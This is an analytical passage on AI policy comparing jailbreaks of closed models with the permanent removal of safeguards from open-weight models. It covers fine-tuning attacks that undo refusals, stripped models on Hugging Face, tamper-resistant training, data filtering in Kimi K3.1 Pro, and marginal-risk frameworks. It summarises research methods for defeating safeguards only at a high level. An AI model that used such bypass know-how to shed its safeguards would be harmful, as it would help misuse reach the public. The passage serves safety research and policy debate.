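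It is hard to say how much bans help. AISI mentions them among the safeguards that companies use but did not measure their effect, and a banned user may be able to return with a new or stolen account. Anthropic has its contractors look for leaked credentials as well as jailbreaks. Leaked credentials are a particular concern for Anthropic because it gives some vetted users access to models without the usual filters, and anyone who took over one of those accounts would not need a jailbreak to get the filtered material.

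### Withdrawing the model

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 was not a response to a jailbreak. The other prominent withdrawal was more closely related to jailbreaks, though it is unclear how closely.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to cut off all users to comply. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the company also said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account of the government's reasons, which may not have been purely technical. In the report that Willison quoted, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the models' return might depend on a change of attitude at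 the company, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

Anthropic restored the models on July 1. When it announced Fable 5's return, it described which kinds of hacking its filters were meant to block and published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

Both cases support the reply's claim that a provider can withdraw a closed model. They also suggest that companies will seldom do so over an ordinary jailbreak, because honest users would lose access too, and Anthropic withdrew its model only after a government order.

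### When customers can fine-tune a closed model

A provider can undermine its own safeguards by selling access to fine-tuning. In a 2023 experiment by Qi and colleagues, training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples made it answer most harmful prompts, and cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API. Stanford HAI's brief on the experiment reports that 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag could also undo the safeguards, and that training on ordinary, harmless datasets weakened them somewhat. The brief concludes that closed models with fine-tuning are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile".

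Providers have since added more screening, and researchers have got past it. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune. OpenAI screened the training data, as did Amazon's Bedrock, which offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The most effective attack achieved close to the maximum StrongREJECT score on nearly every model, for about $50 and a few hours of training. To check for lost ability, the researchers tested four of the OpenAI models on MMLU. Three scored about as well as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

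This is a better substitute for a stripped open model than most jailbreaks are. Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model that people can fine-tune amounts to also releasing its "evil twin".

Gomes (2026) goes further in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, arguing that restricting the release of weights deals with only one route to the problem and leaves the underlying vulnerability in place, because fine-tuning also breaks the safeguards of closed models. Restriction may even make matters worse by pushing people from auditable services towards smuggled chips and unsupervised models. It would also make countries without the means to train their own models more dependent on foreign companies.

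The last two points don't depend on fine-tuning APIs and need a separate answer. The first does, but these APIs are an optional service, not a fixed part of closed models. A provider can screen training data more strictly, offer fine-tuning only to customers it has vetted, or restrict it to weaker models. When Murphy and colleagues ran their tests, the strongest model that Anthropic's customers could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024. The provider can also filter a fine-tuned model's answers, although many harmful ones got through in these tests. If none of that works, the provider can stop selling fine-tuning and shut down every fine-tuned copy at once.

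Gomes would rather put controls into the chips that run AI models, for instance by logging training runs and limiting how much computing unverified users can do. These controls might catch large projects, but they seem less likely to catch someone removing a downloaded model's refusals, because, as Gomes points out, that takes a negligible amount of computing.

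## Is the loss of safeguards permanent, and how much risk does it add?

Released weights are ordinary computer files, so people who have downloaded them can keep, change and share them without ever contacting the developer again.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. If a developer releases a corrected version, users have to choose to install it, and someone who removed the safeguards on purpose has no reason to.

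Hosting sites can make stripped copies harder to find. In early October 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found another stripped GLM-5.3 from the same uploader still on the site (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Transformer, 2026). One file-sharing site offers open models as torrents, which users pass directly to each other, and advertises that nobody can ever take them down. A torrent becomes unavailable if everyone stops sharing it, but a few people are enough to keep a popular model available.

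### What "permanent" means

A copy stripped of its safeguards stays usable, but whether it becomes less useful over time depends on the type of harm. For hacking, it can become less effective as defenses improve. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026, the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Those exploits don't work on computers with the fixes installed.

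Other harms don't lessen over time in this way. A model that can make a fake sexual image of a real person can still do so after better models exist. If a model ever gave a novice enough help to build a biological weapon, a stronger successor would not make that help less dangerous. An old model can also become more capable if the person who has its weights connects it to a search engine or gives it documents written after it was trained.

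### How common stripped models are

In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, according to Stokel-Walker. Casper and colleagues had already counted thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards. The 6,500 figure is rough because uploaders choose the tags themselves. It also often includes the same model several times, in different sizes and formats, but leaves out private copies.

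It is also weak evidence about misuse. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and plenty of people want such a model for harmless reasons. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but thought that offering stripped models to everyone was a different matter. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that a skilled team has to do the work only once, and then people with no skill can download the result.

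Even a careful release does not prevent the loss of safeguards. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3, then opened an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Anthropic still found that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safeguards were gone.

The strongest open models are harder to run, which gives some protection. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 20 times what Lermen and colleagues needed for Llama 2. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the risk from the largest models. But attackers can rent the hardware, and smaller models keep improving.

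### Building safeguards into the weights

The loss of safeguards would matter less if fine-tuning could not remove them. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to achieve this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) by attacking the model repeatedly while they trained it. In simplified form, their method looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

harm(attack(θ)) + λ × damage(θ)

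Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated round of harmful fine-tuning. The first term measures how capable of harm the model is afterward, averaged over many attacks. The second measures how much worse the defense makes the model at ordinary tasks, and λ sets the balance between the two. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

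Qi and colleagues then tested this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (ICLR 2025). They found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples differently, could defeat a defence that had looked durable. This is a serious weakness because an attacker with a private copy can try as many variations as they like and needs only one to work. Since then, Kuo and colleagues have bypassed two such safeguards without fine-tuning.

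Attempts to make a trained model forget what it knows have worked little better. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned, because the unlearning methods had mostly hidden it instead of removing it.

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with material related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about those threats. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as safeguards added after training had, and did no worse than the unfiltered models on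 unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

This is the best result so far for a safeguard in the weights, but the filtered models could still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool. Casper and colleagues also conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies, such as willingness to answer harmful requests. A model can learn to comply from a few examples, but it needs far more training to learn a missing field of knowledge. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where harmful and useful skills overlap so much.

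### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of a successor to Kimi K3. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model and promised the weights by November 4. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, so it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

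Moonshot then ran an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had up to three attempts to build a working exploit. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
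| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the new version still gained 47.7 percentage points over Kimi K3, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained without the removal. Most of the improvement apparently came from training that also made the model a better programmer, and Moonshot could not drop that training without spoiling the product.

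Nobody seems to have published a test of whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. *Deep Ignorance* gives only weak grounds for optimism, because its models lacked most of a subject, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro can already solve four out of five of the tasks. An attacker would need to teach it comparatively little, although fine-tuning a model of that size is expensive. By November 11 somebody was advertising an "unrestricted" version on Hugging Face. The label refers to refusals, and removing those is much easier than teaching a model what its training left out.

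### Measuring marginal risk

That a loss is permanent does not make it large. Kapoor and colleagues set out how to measure the added danger in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask what risk a release adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
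2. Estimate how much of that risk exists without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found the research insufficient to determine how much risk open models added. The studies often lacked an adequate comparison. For example, a study might show that a model could help a criminal without showing that it helped more than a web search would.

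In an exercise that Gopal and colleagues reported in October 2023, participants pretended to want a pandemic agent and questioned two versions of Llama 2. The original usually refused, but a version without safeguards gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. The researchers concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would let more people acquire such agents, however well the developers had safeguarded the models.

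Critics objected that no control group had tried the same task with only a web search, so nobody could tell whether the model had helped more than a search would. The model without safeguards had also received extra training on virology texts, so the exercise tested more than the removal of refusals. The researchers replied that they were concerned with future models. They had wanted to find out whether safeguards would survive a release, not to show that Llama 2 was more helpful than the internet.

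The reply is partly fair, because the exercise showed that the refusals offered little protection once the weights were public. But the conclusion about access to pandemic agents also requires the model to provide help that people could not easily get elsewhere, and testing that required the missing comparison with people who had only the internet. A January 2024 RAND study led by Mouton included such groups and found no statistically significant difference between their plans for a biological attack and those of groups who also had a language model.

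Both studies are now old. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (July 2026) wrote in the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that models had outperformed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse. Good test scores do not prove that a novice could build a weapon, but a 2024 finding that models add nothing no longer settles the question.

### How far behind are open models?

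Marginal risk also depends on how much better the closed models are. The *Singapore Consensus* puts open models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones, depending on the ability. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of exploit development, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

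The difference was greatest on the hardest tasks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 achieved full control in none of 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. However, the testers had switched off the American models' server-side safeguards, so a criminal would have needed a perfect jailbreak to get the same results that month. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

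Such leads may not last long. Kimi K3 scored about as badly on Moonshot's test as on the government one, but its successor scored 81% on Moonshot's test three months later. This does not show that Moonshot had caught up, because the two tests are different and closed models improved over the same months. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable on long hacking tasks than the open models Irregular had tested before.

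For many harms, the size of the lead hardly matters because earlier releases are already good enough. Narayanan and colleagues made this point about scams and disinformation in 2023. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. Withholding the next model would not take those tools away. But the example also counts against the objection, because open models became the main tools for a serious crime after users modified them.

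Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up even when every release seems acceptable by itself. This is a problem with judging each release only by what it adds. According to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026), Moonshot aimed not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, Kimi K3.1 Pro looks acceptable because DeepSeek's open model had already scored higher on Moonshot's test. But the next developer can use Kimi to justify its own release in the same way.

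### An invented example

The following numbers show how the answer changes with the assumptions. They are invented, except for the $200, which is roughly what it cost to remove Llama 2's safeguards in 2023.

Suppose an attacker wants a year of harmful answers from a closed model. Each jailbreak takes 10 hours to find and lasts a month before the provider blocks it, and each search carries a 5% chance of a ban. The attacker needs 12 jailbreaks, which take 120 hours to find, and the chance of at least one ban is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The attacker could instead remove the safeguards from an equally capable open model once, for $200, with no provider watching.

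Now suppose that a jailbreak takes 10 minutes and the provider never detects anyone.

| | Hard to jailbreak | Easy to jailbreak | Stripped open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort in a year | 120 hours | 2 hours | $200, once |
| Chance of at least one ban | 46% | 0% | No provider to impose one |

If the attacker values an hour at $50, the first closed model costs $6,000 a year and the second $100. The objection holds for the second, since stripping the open model would cost more than jailbreaking the closed one. Without any risk of a ban, the two options cost the same in the first year when each jailbreak takes 20 minutes. (The example ignores the cost of running the models, which could be considerable for a large open one.)

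The result changes again if only the closed model is good enough for the task, because a determined attacker will then spend the 120 hours on jailbreaks. But the closed model's lead makes jailbreaks more valuable only while it lasts. If an open model reaches the same level after nine months, the attacker spends 90 hours on jailbreaks, with a 37% chance of a ban, and can then switch permanently to a stripped model.

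### What each view recommends

People who consider the loss of safeguards decisive tend to favour limits on release. Lermen and colleagues removed Llama 2's safeguards and then called for limiting the distribution of model weights. Such limits would prevent the permanent loss of safeguards in the models they covered, but not in models whose weights are already public. They would also need cooperation between countries, because Chinese companies now publish some of the strongest open models.

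In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor the risks of open models without restricting the weights then available. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds for action, and restrict access later if the evidence justified it. This was a reasonable position because there was little evidence about marginal risk at the time. But evidence of harm may arrive after the model responsible has been downloaded thousands of times, and monitoring can then improve only the decision about the next release.

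Under proposals from 2026, developers would gather the evidence before release by testing what an attacker could turn their model into. The *Singapore Consensus* lists deliberately retraining models to be harmful as a research priority for such tests, along with filtering training data, which Bengio and colleagues consider the hardest safeguard to remove. Tse and colleagues go further and call testing retrained models necessary for open release. They would also set a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add safeguards to open models after release. Open models far less capable than the best closed ones would need only light checks.

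Z.AI benefits from rules that let it keep publishing weights, but these rules would still be demanding if companies followed them. A test can underestimate the risk if it simulates a weak attack or if better fine-tuning methods appear after the release. An obvious first test for Kimi K3.1 Pro would be to fine-tune the released version on the hacking data that Moonshot removed and measure how much of the missing 9.5 percentage points it regains.
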